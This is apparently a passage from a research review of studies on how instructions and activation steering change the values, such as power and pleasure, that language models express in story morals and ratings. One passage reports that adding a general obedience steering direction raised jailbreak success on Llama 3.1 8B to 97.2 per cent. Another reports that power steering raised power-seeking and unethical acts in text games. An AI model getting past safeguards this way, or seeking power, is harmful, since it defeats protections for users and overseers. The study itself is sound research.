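None of this shows that pretraining text emphasizes power less than human readers do. Christian and colleagues compared one-word answers from different models and had no human baseline. Their results do suggest a simple way to test whether pretraining shapes the morals that models draw from stories. If it does, chat models built on Gemma should draw more lessons about love and friendship than those built on Llama, even after similar chat training.

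### Signs of a penalty

In Wu and Piper's results, the contested values are nearly the same as the rare ones. According to Gemini's labels, the seven values that people expressed most often all became more common in both models' morals, and the three they expressed least often (tradition, hedonism and power) all became less common. Sharpening would produce this pattern without any specific penalty on power. But a penalty on contested values would produce it too, because those three values are also the contested ones. GPT-4o's labels fit the pattern less neatly.

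The role-playing experiment by Jun and colleagues separates the explanations better. A model that followed the most likely reading of a villain's profile should have played the villain, but OLMo became much worse at this after DPO. Sharpening could explain the decline only if the model's most likely portrayal was already too kind, which is possible because many familiar stories soften or redeem their villains. A penalty on malicious language explains it more directly.

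Malice and power are different, however. If the preferred and rejected answers in common preference datasets mostly express similar values, as Bhatia and colleagues argue, those datasets are unlikely to create a penalty on power itself. Yi and colleagues' results also suggest that models write ambitious characters well enough when those characters mean well.

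## Can instructions or steering bring contested values back?

A short instruction is enough to make chat models endorse power and pleasure in questionnaires and in their ratings of advice. The evidence so far suggests that models can also express both values in story morals but leave them out by default. Alternatively, they may lack the ability, perhaps because training damaged it. Asking models for a lesson about ambition would help test this, but nobody seems to have tried such an instruction on story morals. Models also play selfish characters less faithfully than kind ones, even on request, so an instruction may restore these values less in fiction than in questionnaires.

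### Telling a model what to value

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, tested whether a model instructed to hold one value answers like a person who holds it. They began each question by asking the model to imagine being someone who greatly values, for example, power or hedonism. They described power as status, prestige and "control or dominance over people and resources", and hedonism as pleasure and enjoying life to the full. Seven chat models, from Llama 3 8B to Qwen3 235B, answered one questionnaire about Schwartz's values and five about behaviour under each of the ten value descriptions.

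When a model receives the power description, its agreement with questions about power shows little, because the description almost repeats them. Changes in its answers about things the description leaves out, such as equality, are more informative. Yehudai and colleagues therefore checked which values rose and fell together. They drew a map for each model, with closely related values near each other, and measured how well it fitted the human map after shifting, turning and resizing it. The models' average scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect fit.

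For behaviour, they correlated each value with each behaviour in people and in the models, then compared the two sets of correlations. If people who value power tend to keep money and people who value benevolence tend to give it away, a model scores well when its answers show the same two links. Agreement averaged 0.78 for a game about keeping or giving away money, 0.73 for everyday behaviour and 0.64 for personality, but only 0.45 for choosing charities and 0.39 for helping others. The score for the money game is one of the least reliable because its human data come from 46 business students.

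These scores combine all ten values, so agreement for power or hedonism could be lower than the average. The models also only reported what they would do. Still, the results suggest that instructions should describe a value as well as name it, because the models' answers formed a less consistent pattern when Yehudai and colleagues gave only the name.

### Pleasure moved the most in GPT-4o

In *Value Portrait*, Han and colleagues report results for each value separately. They gave GPT-4o a profile saying that it valued, for example, power, along with a one-line definition, and had it rate the same advice as before. The table shows how much its score for that value changed from its usual score, and which of the ten values' scores rose most.

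| Value in the profile | Change in that value | Value that rose most |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | +0.77 | Hedonism |
| Tradition | +0.70 | Conformity (+0.75) |
| Universalism | +0.66 | Universalism |
| Security | +0.56 | Self-direction (+0.84) |
| Power | +0.55 | Power |
| Self-direction | +0.48 | Self-direction |
| Conformity | +0.38 | Security (+0.45) |
| Stimulation | +0.33 | Hedonism (+0.67) |
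| Achievement | +0.19 | Self-direction (+0.63) |
| Benevolence | +0.11 | Security (+1.08) |

GPT-4o normally scores slightly below zero for both power and hedonism, so these profiles raised both scores well above zero. The power profile also lowered universalism by 1.10 and benevolence by 0.86, as Schwartz's circle predicts.

On these figures, power and pleasure scores move far more easily than benevolence scores. Han and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o doesn't understand benevolence deeply. A simpler explanation is that its benevolence score was already high, at about 0.66, so it had less room to rise.

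Almost any profile also makes GPT-4o less benevolent. In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues gave it 25 profiles that each stated one fact about a person, such as age, religion or income. Benevolence fell with every profile, by 0.45 on average, while power (+0.06) and hedonism (+0.01) barely changed on average. Compared with these ordinary profiles, the benevolence profile raised benevolence by 0.56, the power profile raised power by 0.49, and the hedonism profile raised hedonism by 0.76. Power is therefore about as easy to raise as benevolence, and hedonism is easier, so GPT-4o shows no special resistance to contested values in this test.

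Rating advice is easier than writing it, however, as GPT-4o's mostly unsuccessful attempts to write replies for a given value showed.

### What an instruction changes inside a model

In *Dual Mechanisms*, Han and colleagues investigated whether a model expresses a value in the same way internally when someone asks for it and when nobody does. They worked mainly with three small chat models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and Llama 3.1 8B. For power, the method works like this:

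1. The model answers 26,334 real requests from chatbot users, once without a special instruction and once with an instruction to prioritise power.
2. GPT-4o-mini sorts each set of answers into those that express power and those that don't.
3. Each layer of the model represents text as a long list of numbers. The researchers average these numbers over the answers that express power and subtract the average over the answers that don't.
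4. They add a multiple of the difference to the model's internal numbers while it answers new questions. This is called steering.

If each list had only two numbers, the answers expressing power might average (3, 1) and the others (1, 1). The difference, (2, 0), is the direction for power, and adding it pushes the model towards answers that express power. Every value has two directions, one from the uninstructed answers and one from the instructed answers. The uninstructed direction for power exists only because the models sometimes expressed power without being asked.

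Steering the larger Qwen model with either direction raised its score for the chosen value on a questionnaire with a six-point scale. Averaged over the ten values, the increase was 1.86 points with the uninstructed direction and 2.44 with the instructed one. Han and colleagues then removed from each direction the part it shared with the other. After that, the uninstructed direction raised scores by only 0.23 points, while the instructed one still raised them by 1.31.

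They also traced the directions to individual neurons, the small units that make up a network. Strengthening the neurons that the two directions share raised scores by 1.28 points. Strengthening the neurons specific to instructed answers raised them by 0.66, and strengthening those specific to uninstructed answers raised them by only 0.03. The shared part of the directions places related values near one another, roughly as Schwartz's circle does. The models seem to use one main representation of each value whether or not they are instructed to express it, so it is even less likely that they are unable to express power.

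The parts that differ between the instructed and uninstructed directions affect how a value is worded. When steering toward achievement, the uninstructed direction produced answers that often used "work" and "project", while the instructed direction favored "achievement", "growth" and "goals". The uninstructed direction also gave more varied wording overall. An instruction to value power might therefore return story morals about power to their human frequency, but in a narrow vocabulary of status and control that few readers would use.

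The instructed directions also contain something unrelated to any particular value. Han and colleagues subtracted the uninstructed direction from the instructed one for each of the ten values, got similar results for all of them, and averaged the differences. They then steered with this average on harmful requests, with a prompt urging the model to comply. On one test, the success rate of these attacks on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 13.3 to 97.2 per cent. Instructions evidently work partly by adding a general push to obey, so a model that writes about power on request may be showing obedience as well as an interpretation of the text.

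Values that started higher also rose less under steering, with a correlation of −0.66 for the uninstructed directions and −0.74 for the instructed ones. This supports the idea that benevolence had little room to rise in GPT-4o, although random error in the starting scores would produce some of this correlation by itself.

### GPT-5 plans a bleaker story

Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Landscape*, studied a task closer to fiction. They gave six models a list of 200 story requirements (50 each on events, style, characters and setting) and asked them to pick the 20 most useful for planning one story. They repeated this 160 times for each combination of model and instruction, shuffling the list every time.

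A model's consistency was measured as the number of requirements that two of its runs had in common, divided by the number that appeared in either. If two runs each choose 20 requirements and share 9, they contain 31 different requirements between them, so the overlap is 9/31, or 0.29. Two runs that chose at random would share about 2, for an overlap of 0.05. With a basic instruction, GPT-5 averaged 0.31, and Qwen-Max, the least consistent model, averaged 0.08.

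Jung and colleagues also calculated how many requirements a model effectively draws on. The number would be 20 if a model always made the same choices and 200 if it used the whole list equally. It was 43 for GPT-5 and 130 for Qwen-Max, so GPT-5 has strong default preferences about what a story needs.

They then told GPT-5 to plan as four different kinds of writer.

| Instruction to GPT-5 | Overlap between runs | Effective number of requirements |
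|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.307 | 42.8 |
| Risk-taking writer who avoids sanitised outcomes | 0.315 | 41.9 |
| Cynical writer who exposes futility and moral compromise | 0.324 | 41.0 |
| Hopeful writer who leaves readers uplifted | 0.337 | 39.9 |
| Cautious writer who keeps to widely accepted morals | 0.432 | 33.3 |

The cynical and risk-taking instructions hardly changed how varied GPT-5's choices were. But when Jung and colleagues plotted how often it chose each requirement, the hopeful and cynical versions covered sharply different parts of the plot, so GPT-5 can move away from uplifting stories when asked. The plot doesn't show whether its choices moved towards power or pleasure, and a story about futility may well condemn ambition.

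Choosing requirements is also easier than meeting them. A model could pick a ruthless heroine from the list and then soften her in the story. The same group's earlier study, *Style over Story* (2025), introduced the list and treats these choices as evidence of how a model plans, not of what it would write.

The cautious instruction had the largest effect on variety. It asked for widely accepted morals, which is close to what Wu and Piper asked of their models. It also asked for clear endings and no disturbing material, so the request about morals may not have caused the whole effect. The result still adds to the suspicion that Wu and Piper's prompt helped cause the shortage they found.

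### The case for keeping the default

If an instruction can restore a value, the default should arguably be left alone. Anyone who wants a reading about power can ask for one, while a model that favoured power or pleasure everywhere might do harm. Readers also tend to like the morals that models already write.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide evidence about the harm in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*. They trained a version of Llama 2 7B, an older model, on each of 154 sets of value priorities. Of these sets, 140 came from real people's answers to a European survey. The other 14 were extreme, treating one value or one broad group of values as important and everything else as unimportant. Each version learned to argue as a person with its priorities would and to predict which statements that person would agree with.

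Choi and colleagues then had the models complete each of 3,000 sentence openings likely to provoke offensive text ten times. On average, 30.9 per cent of the openings led to at least one toxic completion, compared with 17.0 per cent before the training. Toxic training texts do not explain the increase, since a classifier rated only five of more than 8,000 texts as even potentially toxic. When the researchers described the same priorities in the prompt instead of training the model on them, the rate was almost unchanged at 17.7 per cent, which makes instruction much safer than retraining on this measure.

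In a test of negative remarks about social groups, by contrast, the rate rose from 7.6 to 18.5 per cent with training and to 16.3 per cent with the prompt. But ordinary instruction training on Alpaca raised it to 15.9 per cent, so much of the increase may be unrelated to values.

Choi and colleagues also examined which values went with harmful answers to dangerous requests:

- Versions that gave more weight to hedonism did worse on sexual content, child abuse, physical harm and political campaigning.
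- Those that gave more weight to power did worse on hate speech and discrimination, but better on deception, physical violence, terrorism and privacy.
- Some popular values also had harmful links. Self-direction went with sexual content, and universalism with deception and political campaigning.

In one of the two sets of requests, self-direction and universalism had the strongest links to harm, so the contested values don't stand out as the dangerous ones. Ten values and 25 types of harm also make 250 possible links, and about a dozen of these would look significant by chance. The link between universalism and deception, which Choi and colleagues find hard to explain, may be one of them.

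Telling the models to disregard a value made their responses less harmful. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful, models trained towards self-direction averaged 4.10 on requests for sexual content. This fell to 2.45 when they were told to disregard self-direction, and to 2.87 when they were told to be safe. An instruction to disregard universalism lowered the score for deception from 3.43 to 2.69. Such instructions helped less in three newer models without the value training, where a plain safety instruction worked better in seven of nine comparisons. Choi and colleagues didn't test instructions to disregard power or hedonism.

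The steering experiments in *Dual Mechanisms* give clearer evidence about power. Han and colleagues steered a model as it played text adventure games that record how often a player seeks power or acts unethically. Steering with the two directions for power raised power-seeking by 6.6 and 11.3 per cent and unethical acts by 9.0 and 12.3 per cent, while the directions for benevolence lowered both.

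This is a good reason not to make power a general goal for a model that acts on people's behalf, but a much weaker reason to leave power out of the model's interpretations of texts. A model can report that a novel presents its heroine's ambition as admirable without seeking power itself, just as a critic can.

### Readers who don't know what to ask for

People can ask for a missing value only if they know it is missing. A novelist who wants a ruthless heroine can say so, but one who asks for three possible endings gets the model's default and may never notice that the heroine doesn't enjoy her victory in any of them. Jung and colleagues point out that people now use models widely for narrative writing, so the dispositions developers build into these models affect what they systematically produce.

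Scholars who use models to read thousands of novels have a harder problem, because an instruction to look for power applies to every novel, including those that have little to do with it. Whether the instruction corrects the readings depends on why power was missing. In the earlier worked example, a penalty on power and a pull towards the most common reading each lowered the share of power readings from 7 to 2.7 per cent in a story where few readers saw power. An instruction that restores the 7 per cent has to multiply the odds of a power reading by about 2.7. In a story where 60 per cent of readers see power, the same instruction also corrects for a penalty, raising the model's share from 36 to 60 per cent. But a pull towards the most common reading would already have raised the share in that story to 64 per cent, and the instruction would raise it further, to 83 per cent.

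A scholar might instead ask the model to read as different kinds of people, hoping to recover the range of human responses. Results from *Value Portrait* suggest that this would work poorly for pleasure. Han and colleagues gave GPT-4o profiles of different people and compared its scores with survey answers from 37,498 Europeans. The Europeans' hedonism scores fall steadily with age, from 0.26 above average among people aged 20 to 39 to 0.37 below average among those over 80, but GPT-4o's score hardly changed with the age in its profile. Its score was 0.74 higher for a left-wing profile than for a right-wing one, while left-wing and right-wing Europeans differed by only 0.03. Readings collected this way could therefore miss a real disagreement about pleasure between age groups and show a political one that barely exists.

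Adjusting the strength of the instruction is more promising. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tests ten models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4, with instructions graded from "strongly values" to "strongly rejects", and compares each reply with the model's reply when given no such instruction. Researchers could do the same with story morals, using one group of novels to find the instruction strength at which a model mentions power as often as human readers do. They could then check whether the match holds on other novels, some about power and some not.
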